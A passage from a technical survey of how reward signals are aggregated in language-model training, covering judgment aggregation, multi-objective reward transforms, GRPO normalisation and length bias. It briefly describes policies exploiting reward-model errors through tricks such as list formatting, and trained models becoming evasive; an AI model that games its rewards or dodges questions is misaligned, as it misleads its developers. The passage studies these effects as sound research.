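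This is the discursive dilemma. The usual example is a court of three judges who must decide whether a contract was valid and whether the defendant broke it. Kornhauser and Sager described the problem in 1986, though *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) traces earlier versions to 1952 and 1922. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* calls voting by criterion the premise-based procedure and voting by person the conclusion-based one. A better voting rule for each question doesn't remove the problem. In *Aggregating sets of judgments* (2004), List and Pettit discuss their earlier proof that no procedure meeting a few minimal conditions always gives consistent collective judgments. In essence, the procedure must accept any consistent individual judgments, treat all people alike, and decide every question by the same rule,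 using only people's answers to that question.

Adding criteria sharpens the conflict. If honesty is a third criterion and each of the three raters objects to a different criterion, every criterion passes by two to one, but no rater would accept the response.

The conflict arises because requiring both criteria is a nonlinear step. If the developers instead score each yes as 1 and add up the scores, the response gets 4/3 whether they add or average first. Averaging each criterion separately also loses information about how many raters said yes to both. If 60% of raters call a response helpful and 60% call it safe, the share who call it both could be anything from 20% to 60%.

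Coyne's distinction between raters who supply evidence and raters who represent the public applies here too. If safety and helpfulness are matters of fact, there is a good case for voting by criterion, because raters 2 and 3 each object alone. If the raters represent people who have to live with the response as a whole, that case is weaker, because two of the three don't want the response.

### One reward model for two objectives

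Developers can also mix the objectives earlier, by pooling the labels. In one half of Anthropic's public dataset of chatbot conversations, raters chose the more helpful response, and in the other half they chose the more harmless one. A reward model trained on both halves gets no input showing which question a rater was answering, so the question becomes hidden context, and the fitted reward follows a Borda score averaged over both objectives.

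Siththaranjan and colleagues tested how this affects safety. They collected jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and paired a safe response to each with a harmful one. They then measured how often a reward model scored the harmful response higher, and how often its scores matched raters' judgments of helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

| Reward model | Training labels | Prefers harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
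|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both, pooled | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, low quantile | Both, pooled | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both, pooled | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, low quantile | Both, pooled | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Pooling lets a large win on one objective offset a loss on the other. Suppose raters pick a harmful answer over a refusal 95% of the time when asked about helpfulness and 15% of the time when asked about harmlessness. The harmful answer's pooled win rate is 55%, so it gets a higher reward than the refusal.

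The last four rows use distributional preference learning, which gives each response a distribution of scores instead of a single score. The mean-and-variance version learns a mean $\mu(y)$ and a spread $s(y)$, and predicts

$$P(y\succ z) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(y)-\mu(z)}{\sqrt{s(y)^2+s(z)^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Training maximises the likelihood of the raters' choices, as usual. A wide spread pulls a response's win rates towards one half. If $y$'s mean is 2 units higher and both spreads are 0.7, $y$ should win 98% of the time. With a spread of 3 for $y$, it should win only 74%. Responses that do well on one objective and badly on the other produce such muddled results, so they get wide spreads. The categorical version instead learns a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores, which lets a distribution have two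 separate peaks.

The extra information in a distribution helps only if the ranking uses it. Siththaranjan and colleagues ranked responses by the score at the bottom 1% of each distribution, which for a normal distribution is $\mu - 2.33\,s$. A harmful answer with mean 1 and spread 2 then scores −3.7, below a refusal with mean 0 and spread 0.5, which scores −1.2. Ranking this way cut the categorical model's rate of harmful preferences from 32.1% to 13.4% and left its accuracy on helpfulness unchanged. Both distributional models did worse than the standard one when responses were ranked by mean score. So the improvement comes from replacing an average over objectives with something close to a minimum.

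The spreads can also warn developers of a problem even if they don't know its cause. In the mean-and-variance model, differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness labels and 77% on the harmlessness labels, but only 53% on the pooled labels.

These figures describe reward models, and the test didn't include training a policy on them. The low quantile also doesn't identify the weak objective. A refusal that helps nobody may have a wide spread too, and a policy trained this way could become evasive. The developers know which question each rater in this dataset answered, so they could train two reward models instead. The distributional method is more useful when nobody recorded the difference, for example because raters interpreted the same instructions differently.

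### Transforming rewards before adding them

With a separate reward model for each objective, the usual next step is a weighted sum, which still lets a high score on one objective make up for a low score on another. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive an alternative from a description of the policy they want. It should write what the reference policy would write if someone kept only the good responses. By Bayes' rule, this means multiplying each response's probability by the chance that it is good. An exponent controls the strength:

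$$\pi(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\; p(\text{good}\mid x,y)^{1/\gamma}$$

The KL-penalised objective with reward $u$ gives a policy proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(u/\gamma)$. The two policies are the same if $u = \log p(\text{good}\mid x,y)$.

It remains to say what "good" means. Wang and colleagues count a response as good if a rater would prefer it to a chosen reference response $y_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Under the Bradley–Terry model this has probability $\sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,y_{\mathrm{ref}}))$. With several objectives, and assuming that the judgments on them are independent for any given response, the chance that a response is good on all of them is the product of the separate chances. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

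$$u(x,y) = \sum_k \log\sigma\big(r_k(x,y) - r_k(x,y_{\mathrm{ref},k})\big)$$

Adding the transformed rewards therefore acts as a logical AND. Wang and colleagues compare a balanced response with a lopsided one. In the table, each raw reward is the log-odds of beating the reference response:

| Response | Chance of being good on A | Chance of being good on B | Sum of raw rewards | Chance of being good on both |
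|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.90 | 0.90 | 4.39 | 0.81 |
| Lopsided | 0.45 | 0.99 | 4.39 | 0.45 |

With equal starting odds and $\gamma = 1$, a policy trained on the raw sum writes both responses equally often, while one trained on the transformed sum writes the balanced response about 1.8 times as often as the other. At $\gamma = 0.1$, the raw-sum policy still writes both equally often, but the transformed-sum policy writes the balanced response about 395 times as often. Applying the transformation after adding the rewards would leave both responses equally frequent, because equal sums stay equal when transformed.

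The log-sigmoid is nearly a straight line far below the reference response and nearly flat far above it. If one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%, then with $\gamma = 1$, raw rewards make the second about ten times as likely relative to the first, while transformed rewards make it 1.01 times as likely. A learned reward model probably can't tell such responses apart reliably, so the flat part also reduces what the policy can gain by exploiting the model's errors.

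### Why each prompt needs its own zero

Bradley–Terry data determine the rewards for each prompt only up to an additive constant. This constant cancels when two responses are compared by a weighted sum of rewards, but not when the rewards first pass through a log-sigmoid. Suppose two responses to a prompt have rewards of 0 and 2. Their transformed rewards differ by 0.57. If the reward model scores everything on this prompt 5 units higher, the difference shrinks to 0.006. If it scores everything 5 units lower, the difference grows to 1.96. All three versions fit the raters' choices equally well, but this prompt would have almost no effect on training in the second and a strong effect in the third. When two objectives are combined, an accidental offset in one reward model could leave that objective with almost no influence on a prompt.

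Centring, which subtracts the reference response's reward, cancels the offset. Wang and colleagues tested centring and the log-sigmoid on helpfulness, separately and together. Centring alone changed nothing, as expected from the theory, the log-sigmoid alone made results worse, and the combination improved them.

The reference response also replaces the weights. A lower standard for one objective is easier to meet, so training shifts to the others sooner. When training for harmlessness alone, the researchers used canned refusals such as "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness, they used the estimated 85th percentile of rewards for the starting model's responses. They chose lower standards when training for both, since a policy rarely excels at both.

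They trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to be helpful and harmless, and measured how often its responses beat the starting model's median on both at once. The transformed sum did better than the best of nine weighted sums at every distance from the starting model. It also did better without any training, when they picked the best of up to 191 samples, so the gain doesn't depend on the training algorithm. The measure somewhat favours the transformed sum, which is designed to produce the responses the measure counts, those that are good on both objectives. But the policies trained on a transformed reward also relied less on known tricks, such as turning answers into lists or telling people to consult a professional.

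The independence assumption brings back the discursive dilemma. For the response that the three raters judged, the method would multiply 2/3 by 2/3 and get 44%, although only a third of the raters found it both helpful and safe. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that separate reward models can't reveal such interactions. Each reward model has already averaged over raters, so the AND combines averages rather than individual raters' verdicts.

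### A steeper penalty for bad scores

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, take a curve from economics. The Inada conditions describe a good whose first units are enormously valuable and whose later units add less and less, as bread does for someone who is starving. Their transformation has a threshold $t$, a penalty factor $b$ and a curvature $c$:

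$$T(r) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{(r-t+1)^{1-c}-1}{1-c} & \text{if } r > t\\[2mm] b\,(r-t) & \text{if } r \le t\end{cases}$$

When $c = 1$, the upper line becomes $\log(r-t+1)$. They chose $t = 0$, $b = 2$ and $c = 1$ by searching over settings, and they transformed only the harmlessness reward. A response with helpfulness 3 and harmlessness −1 has the same raw sum, 2, as a response with 1 on both. After the transformation, the first response gets 3 − 2 = 1 and the second gets 1 + log 2 ≈ 1.69.

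They trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on the transformed rewards and had a larger Gemma model compare its responses with those of a model trained on the untransformed sum. Excluding ties, the transformed version won 75% of comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness. The penalty below the threshold mattered more than the curve above it. Without the penalty, helpfulness dropped sharply because the model began to dodge questions.

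The baseline gave both rewards equal weight, so part of the gain may come from giving harmlessness more weight when it is low. Wang and colleagues' comparison with nine different weightings is a more demanding test. The Inada version also uses one threshold for all prompts, so it is vulnerable to the offset problem. Despite the name, its slope below the threshold is a constant 2, so enough helpfulness can still make up for extreme harm.

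### Several reward models for one objective

Developers sometimes train an ensemble of reward models on the same objective because each model makes its own errors. Suppose five models all give response A a score of 2. Four of them give response B a score of 4, and the fifth gives it −3. B has the higher mean (2.6 against 2), but A has the higher minimum. Using the mean leads to the right choice if the fifth model has made a mistake, while using the minimum does so if B exploits a weakness that the other four models share.

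The mean works best when errors are independent. If each model's error has a standard deviation of 1, averaging five independent models reduces it to 0.45. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces it only to 0.77, and adding more models can't bring it below 0.71. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier studies of ensembles which found that models trained on similar data share errors. Taking the minimum score doesn't help either when every model overrates the same response.

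Taking the minimum across reward models has the same problems as taking it across groups of people. An arbitrary offset in the scores can let one model determine the result, unless developers subtract each model's score for a common reference response. Taking the minimum before averaging over responses penalises every response that any model scores poorly, while averaging first, as MaxMin-RLHF does, lets a model's high scores on some responses compensate for its low scores on others.

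### Adding rewards before or after normalising them

Reinforcement learning adds another nonlinear step, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of rewards within a group of responses to the same prompt. With several rewards, developers usually add them first and normalise the total. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, propose the opposite order. With weights $w_k$, and with means and standard deviations (SD) taken over the group, the two advantages are

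$$\frac{\sum_k w_k r_k - \mathrm{mean}\big(\sum_k w_k r_k\big)}{\mathrm{SD}\big(\sum_k w_k r_k\big)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_k-\mathrm{mean}(r_k)}{\mathrm{SD}(r_k)}$$

GDPO then normalises the second kind across the whole training batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

Their simplest case has two responses and two rewards that are each 0 or 1:

| Total rewards | Add, then normalise | Normalise, then add |
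|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −1 and +1 | −1 and +1 |
| 0 and 2 | −1 and +1 | −2 and +2 |
| 1 and 2 | −1 and +1 | −1 and +1 |

Liu and colleagues use the sample standard deviation, which turns 1 and 2 into 0.71 and 1.41. Adding first gives a response that wins on both rewards no more advantage than one that wins on a single reward. In *BalCapRLa*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove the general version for continuous rewards. If the competing responses are fixed, adding first gives any two reward profiles with the same total the same advantage.

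Normalising each reward before summing doesn't always separate responses with equal totals either. Liu and colleagues give an example with three responses that each total 1, where two earn the first reward and one earns the second. With equal weights, all three advantages are zero, although the paper says GDPO makes them nonzero. The second reward is one minus the first, so the two normalised values cancel. With three rewards, the advantages can differ. If two of four responses earn only the first reward, one earns only the second and one earns only the third, GDPO gives −0.15 to the two that earned the first reward and +0.15 to the others. Normalising first therefore favours responses that earn rewards few others in the group earn.

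Liu and colleagues tested both orders on tool calling, which requires a model to call outside software in a fixed format. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 32.8% accuracy over five runs with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. Its rate of correct formatting was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation would also distinguish totals of 1 and 2, but the model scored 0% on formatting when they tested this.

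On maths problems with one reward for correctness and another for staying under 4,000 tokens, GDPO broke the length limit less often than GRPO in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. It was more accurate in ten, tied in one and less accurate in four. Its largest accuracy gain over GRPO was on AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, where a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. The same model scored 29.8% before training, so GDPO mostly avoided the accuracy loss that GRPO caused while shortening the answers.

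Lowering the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect with either method, because the length reward was much easier to earn. Giving the length reward only to correct responses, which adds another logical AND before the sum, worked better. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way with GDPO scored 57.7% on AIME, compared with 53.1% under the separate rewards.

### One unsafe response among sixteen

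The order matters most for rewards that seldom vary. Suppose a group has 16 responses, and a safety check gives 1 to fifteen of them and 0 to the last. The mean is 0.9375 and the standard deviation is 0.242, so normalising safety by itself gives the unsafe response

$$\frac{0-0.9375}{0.242} = -3.87$$

The developers might also use a quality reward with a standard deviation of 3. If it is uncorrelated with safety in this group, the unsafe response has exactly average quality, and the total reward has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3^2 + 0.242^2} = 3.01$. If the developers add the rewards before normalizing, the unsafe response gets −0.9375/3.01, or about −0.31, so training hardly discourages it.

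If the unsafe response also has unusually high quality, the order can reverse the direction of training. Suppose its quality is 6 units above average, or two standard deviations. Adding the rewards first gives it an advantage of about +1.76, so training makes unsafe responses like it more likely. Normalising each reward first gives 2 − 3.87 = −1.87, before the batch-level step, so training makes them less likely.

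Developers who add first could get much the same effect by multiplying the safety reward by about 12, the ratio of the two standard deviations. GDPO sets this factor automatically and separately for each prompt. As Olaleye and colleagues show, if the normalisation statistics count as fixed, GDPO maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_k \frac{w_k}{s_k(x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_k(x,y)\big]\Big]$$

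where $s_k(x)$ is the standard deviation of reward $k$ on prompt $x$. Adding first keeps the developers' weights within each prompt. Normalising first replaces them with weights that grow as a reward varies less.

If a share $p$ of the group fails the check, each failing response gets $-\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which is −1 when half of them fail and −3.87 when one in 16 does. A harmless response also gets −3.87 if the checker fails it by mistake and passes the other 15. The problem can be worse with continuous rewards. In one of Olaleye and colleagues' experiments, the length reward of acceptable responses ranged only from 0.61 to about 0.76. When every response in a group was acceptable, GDPO stretched these trivial differences to a standard deviation of 1.

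No form of normalisation helps when a group contains no failures. If each response has a 1% chance of being unsafe, about 85% of groups of 16 are entirely safe, and in those groups the safety reward contributes nothing to either method's advantages.

### Rewards that move together

Olaleye and colleagues also object that adding normalised rewards counts correlated rewards several times. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 1, format 0.5 and length 0.3. If format and length always rise and fall together, they effectively act as one reward with a weight of 0.8. Conditional rewards make such correlation common. If a response can earn format and length rewards only when its accuracy is above zero, all three drop to zero together.

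Their remedy is to whiten the normalised rewards before taking the weighted sum. They multiply the list of rewards by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, where $\Sigma$ is the matrix of correlations between rewards, so that the results are uncorrelated. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on tool calling. Training reward in the table is the weighted reward averaged over training, and it isn't comparable between rows.

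| Number of rewards | Training reward: GRPO, GDPO, whitened | Accuracy on new prompts: GRPO, GDPO, whitened |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.986, 0.985, 0.970 | 0.479, 0.474, 0.457 |
| 3 | 1.013, 1.089, 1.130 | 0.397, 0.446, 0.438 |
| 4 | 1.116, 1.257, 1.306 | 0.519, 0.516, 0.486 |

Whitening raised the training reward with three and four rewards, but accuracy on new prompts was no better with three and lower with four. The researchers advise against using it to improve accuracy. The table also weakens the case for GDPO, since plain GRPO is at least as accurate on new prompts in two of the three settings. The results cover one task and one small model, and the accuracy figures for four rewards come from only two runs.

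Whitening can train a policy to avoid something the developers reward. With two rewards weighted $a > b$, whitening makes the second one's effective weight negative when their correlation exceeds $2ab/(a^2+b^2)$, which is 0.55 for weights of 1 and 0.3. On school maths problems, a correct answer in the required format earned both rewards, and the correlation was about 0.98 early in training. The policy learned to give correct answers in the wrong format, and its format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 while its accuracy kept rising.

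Whether correlated rewards need correcting depends on what the weights mean. If a developer wants 1 point for accuracy and 0.3 for format, a response that earns both should get 1.3, however often the two occur together. Correction makes sense only if the weights are meant for separate qualities that the rewards measure with some overlap.

*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) keeps the plain sum of the rewards and changes only the divisor. The variance of a sum is the sum of its parts' variances and covariances, so the reward with the largest scale dominates that variance. In the paper's example with three rewards, one reward's variance accounts for 91% of the total. CorrGRPO replaces each covariance with a correlation, which does not depend on scale. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way solved an average of 51.5% of problems on four programming benchmarks, compared with 48.9%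 for GDPO and 47.3% for GRPO.

This doesn't solve the problem of the unsafe response. All responses to a prompt share the same divisor, so the method changes only how much each prompt counts. Each response keeps the sign and rank it has when developers add first, so the unsafe response of unusually high quality would still get a positive advantage.

Other successors to GDPO adjust the weights during training. *SAW* (2026) adjusts them by stage of training, based on the observation that the correctness reward levels off quickly while the format reward is still changing. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the weight of each normalised reward by $(1-m)^{a}$, where $m$ is the average reward across the batch as a fraction of its possible range and $a$ sets the strength of the adjustment. An objective that the policy has nearly mastered therefore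 gets little weight. On maths problems, this method beat GDPO on correctness in 12 of 15 comparisons, with one training run for each configuration.

The easy objectives in those maths tests were length and format, where an occasional lapse does little harm. Applied to safety, the discount would undo the large penalty that GDPO gives to rare failures. Suppose 99% of responses in a batch pass the safety check and half are correct. With $a = 1$, the weights are 0.01 for safety and 0.5 for correctness. Take a group of 16 in which half the answers are correct and one of the correct ones is unsafe. GDPO gives the unsafe answer 1 − 3.87 = −2.87 before the batch-level step. The discounted version gives it 0.5 − 0.04 = +0.46. The penalty for an unsafe response therefore shrinks as the policy becomes safer.

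## Averaging over tokens, responses and prompts

Once every response has an advantage, the training algorithm combines the batch into a single update. It averages over the tokens in each response, the responses to each prompt, and the prompts. Many algorithms divide by the length of a response, and GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, so these are not plain averages.

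### Long and short responses

Suppose a group contains one response of 100 tokens and one of 1,000. If the algorithm averages over the tokens within each response and then over the two responses, each response gets half the weight, so a token in the long response counts a tenth as much as a token in the short one. If the algorithm pools all 1,100 tokens, every token counts the same and the long response gets 91% of the weight.

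Only pooling matches the goal of maximising expected reward. Because a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens,

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[A(y)\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $A(y)$ is the reward minus a baseline. This formula doesn't divide by length. An algorithm that averages within each response first is in effect using $A(y)/|y|$ as the advantage. If correct responses have an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1, a correct response gets +0.01 at 100 tokens and +0.001 at 1,000, while a wrong response gets −0.01 at 100 tokens and −0.001 at 1,000. Training therefore favours short correct responses and long wrong ones.

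Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified this bias in GRPO. DeepSeek's R1-Zero wrote longer and longer responses as training went on, which many people took as a sign of deeper reasoning. The researchers argue that dividing by length may explain part of this growth. They also found the same division in all five open-source implementations of PPO they checked. GRPO builds on PPO, whose own formula doesn't contain the division. They suspect developers carried it over from pretraining, where texts fill a context of fixed length and dividing by length only rescales the loss.

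Their alternative, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), divides by a constant instead and drops the division by the standard deviation. DAPO, an algorithm by Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, pools the tokens of all responses to a prompt.

| Method | Divides by | Weight of the 1,000-token response | Pull of a prompt whose responses are all ten times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
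| GRPO | Each response's length | 50% | A tenth of its pull in expected reward |
| DAPO | Total tokens in the prompt's group | 91% | A tenth of its pull in expected reward |
| Dr. GRPO | A constant | 91% | The same as in expected reward |

The last column shows that DAPO removes the length bias between responses to the same prompt but not between prompts. A prompt that needs a long proof still counts for less than one that needs a short calculation. Pooling tokens over the whole batch removes this difference by giving every prompt the same divisor.

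Pooling also gives more influence to a single very long response. If fifteen responses have 200 tokens each and the sixteenth has 10,000, the long one makes up 77% of the pooled tokens, compared with 6% of the weight when each response counts equally. Yu and colleagues consider this an advantage. They saw very long responses full of gibberish and repetition, which GRPO penalised too weakly because it spread the penalty over so many tokens. For the same reason, GRPO penalises a harmful sentence too weakly when it appears in a long, otherwise ordinary response.

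The measured effect on length is clearer than the effect on accuracy. When Liu, Chen and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems, GRPO kept lengthening its responses even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers substantially shorter, with similar accuracy. Dr. GRPO removes both divisions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length. Yu and colleagues changed one thing at a time while training a 32-billion-parameter model. Pooling tokens raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 41% to 42%. A gain of one percentage point on an exam with 30 problems could easily be chance, although they averaged 32 attempts at each problem. They value the change mainly because it made training more stable.

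*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) found little difference between Dr. GRPO and standard GRPO in a one-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school maths problems. After 80 training steps, Dr. GRPO scored 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, and standard GRPO scored 52.6% in one run. The training may have been too short for a length bias to build up.

### One ratio for the whole response

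Developers often make several updates from one batch of responses, and by the later updates the policy differs from the version that generated the batch. To correct for this, the algorithm multiplies each term by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the old one. It also clips the ratio, so a term stops contributing to the update once the policy has moved far enough in the direction given by the sign of the advantage.

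GRPO computes and clips a separate ratio for every token. GSPO (group sequence policy optimisation) averages first. It takes the mean of the log-ratios over the response, exponentiates it, and clips the result:

$$s(y) = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\Big)$$

GSPO's ratio for a response is the geometric mean of its token ratios. Suppose one token in a correct response of 1,000 tokens has become 20 times as likely and the others haven't changed. GRPO's usual upper limit of 1.2 removes that token from the update and keeps the other 999. The geometric mean is $20^{1/1000}$, or about 1.0030, which is above the much tighter limits GSPO uses, such as 1.0025, so GSPO drops the whole response. If the response has 10,000 tokens, the geometric mean is only 1.0003, and GSPO keeps every token, including the unusual one. Averaging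 before clipping can therefore let one outlier remove an entire response from the update, or let the outlier itself avoid clipping if the response is long enough.

According to *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), the exact correction for a whole response is the product of its token ratios, but this product can vary wildly. The geometric mean is more stable but doesn't exactly correct for the change in policy. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compared GSPO with a version that kept the clipping but didn't weight by the ratio, and the learning curves mostly overlapped. The comparison used one model and one maths dataset, but it suggests that GSPO's benefits come from clipping whole responses more than from the correction.

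GSPO keeps GRPO's length bias because the gradient of its mean log-ratio also contains the factor $1/|y|$. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model for text and images with each algorithm under otherwise identical settings. The model's responses became longer with GRPO and shorter with GSPO. They attribute the difference to GSPO's clipping, which removes more wrong responses than correct ones. This makes the pull towards short correct responses stronger than the pull towards long wrong ones, whereas in GRPO the two roughly balance.

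Their remedy multiplies each response's term by the response's length, which cancels the division. It raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME by up to 2.9% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.9% for a 30-billion-parameter one, compared with GSPO. The training problems also affect response length. Responses grew longer even with GSPO when the researchers added harder maths problems to the data.

### What the average over prompts maximises

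The rest of this section deals with rewards of 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, so a prompt's average reward is its pass rate $p(x)$. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that several popular algorithms all maximise an objective of the form

$$J_h(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h(p(x))\big]$$

where $h$ is an increasing function. They differ only in the curve they apply to each prompt's pass rate before averaging over prompts. The gradient is $\mathbb{E}_x[h'(p(x))\,\nabla p(x)]$, so the slope $h'(p)$ is the weight that the algorithm gives to a small gain in pass rate on a prompt.

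Three algorithms illustrate this. Their derivations use the fact that $\nabla p$ is the average of $R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$ over responses, where $R(y)$ is 1 if the response is correct and 0 otherwise.

- **Plain reinforcement learning** averages $R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$ over all sampled responses. The expected update is $\nabla p$, so $h(p) = p$.
- **Rejection sampling** averages $\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$ over the correct responses only. Restricting the average to correct responses divides it by the probability of a correct one, so the update is $\nabla p/p = \nabla\log p$ and $h(p) = \log p$.
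- **GRPO** subtracts the mean reward, which doesn't change the expected update, and divides by the standard deviation of a 0-or-1 reward, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The update is $\nabla p/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$.

For GRPO, this result is exact only in the limit of large groups. For rejection sampling, it is exact if the algorithm samples until it finds a fixed number of correct responses. With a fixed number of samples, $h$ is only close to the logarithm.

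| Method | $h(p)$ | Weight at p = 0.01 | Weight at p = 0.9 | Weight at p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | $p$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rejection sampling | $\log p$ | 100 | 1.11 | 1.001 |
| GRPO | $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ | 10.1 | 3.3 | 31.6 |

The logarithm gives extra weight to prompts that the model rarely solves, and gives prompts that it almost always solves about the same weight as plain reinforcement learning does. GRPO gives extra weight to both kinds of prompt. At a pass rate of 0.999, it weights a small gain 31.6 times as heavily as plain reinforcement learning does, so it also puts more emphasis on rare failures.

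The curves also differ in how they treat inequality between prompts. Suppose one model passes each of two prompts 75% of the time, while another passes the first 50% of the time and the second every time. Plain reinforcement learning scores both models 0.75. Rejection sampling averages the logarithms of the pass rates, which gives −0.29 for the even model and −0.35 for the uneven one, so the even model ranks higher. GRPO's curve reverses the ranking, with averages of 2.09 for the even model and 2.36 for the uneven one. Averaging logarithms ranks models by the product of their pass rates, which is Nash welfare applied to prompts instead of people. GRPO's curve is concave below a pass rate of one half and convex above it, so it rewards equality among hard prompts and inequality among easy ones.

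A large weight doesn't guarantee a large update, because the pass rate barely changes near 0 or 1. If a policy has one parameter per prompt, the log-odds of success, then $\nabla p = p(1-p)$ and GRPO's expected update is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This update is largest, at 0.5, for a prompt that the model solves half of the time, and it falls to 0.03 at a pass rate of 0.999.

### Groups with nothing to compare

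Real groups are small, and this weakens GRPO's emphasis on rare failures. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive the exact update for a group in which $k$ of $G$ responses are correct. With $\bar s_+$ for the average of $\nabla\log\pi$ over the correct responses and $\bar s_-$ for its average over the wrong ones, GRPO's update is

$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\;\big(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-\big)$$

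The factor in front is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It is zero when the responses are all correct or all wrong, which happens with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. At a pass rate of 0.999, 99.2% of groups of eight contain no failure, so they give no signal.

Averaging the formula over random groups of eight gives the weights that GRPO actually applies. The table also shows rejection sampling from eight responses:

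| Method, eight samples | p = 0.01 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | 7.7 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| GRPO | 2.6 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

GRPO's weight on rare failures drops from 31.6 to 2.6, only 1.4 times its weight on half-solved prompts. This weight can never exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is also the size of the penalty when exactly one response in the group is wrong. With small groups, GRPO is therefore much closer to plain reinforcement learning than the arcsine formula implies. By Bay and Yearick's approximation, a group would need about 2,500 responses to get 95% of the large-group update at a pass rate of 0.999, though they note that the approximation underestimates the group size needed at such extreme pass rates.

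They also applied their formulas to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 maths problems, each with the results of 64 attempts by a Llama model. With groups of eight, 44% of groups would give no signal, and with groups of 64, 17% still would. Prompts with pass rates below 10% or above 90% would receive 13.9% of the total update under Dr. GRPO and 24.7% under GRPO with very large groups. In their simulation with groups of eight, the shares were 14.3% under Dr. GRPO and 17.0% under GRPO, which fits the nearly flat weights in the table.

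The model solved 11.2% of the problems in either all 64 attempts or none, and Bay and Yearick say that these problems can't give a signal at any group size. This is slightly overstated, because a problem with a true pass rate of 1% has a 53% chance of producing no success in 64 attempts, and larger groups would help with it.

DAPO discards these groups and samples more until the batch is full. This raised Yu and colleagues' AIME score from 42% to 50%, the largest gain from any single change they made. The effect on the objective depends on where the replacements come from. If they come from newly drawn prompts, the relative weights of the prompts don't change, because the discarded groups contributed nothing. If the algorithm resamples the same prompt until its group contains both a success and a failure, the weight at a pass rate of 0.999 rises from 2.6 to about 330. At that pass rate, finding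 a mixed group takes an average of 125 tries.

### Dividing by successes

Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* that the logarithm is the right curve, because ordinary supervised training also maximises the average log-probability of correct answers. Their method, MaxRL, changes the usual algorithm only slightly. If $K$ of $N$ sampled responses are correct, plain reinforcement learning sums $\nabla\log\pi$ over the correct responses and divides by $N$, while MaxRL divides by $K$.

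They prove that the expected update is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac1k\,\nabla\,\text{pass@}k = \frac{1-(1-p)^N}{p}\,\nabla p$$

where pass@$k$ is the probability that at least one of $k$ responses is correct. With one sample, this is plain reinforcement learning. As $N$ grows, the weight approaches $1/p$ and the objective approaches $\log p$. More samples therefore change what MaxRL maximises, whereas in plain reinforcement learning they only make the estimate less noisy. The formula is the same as Davis and Recht's for rejection sampling from a fixed number of responses.

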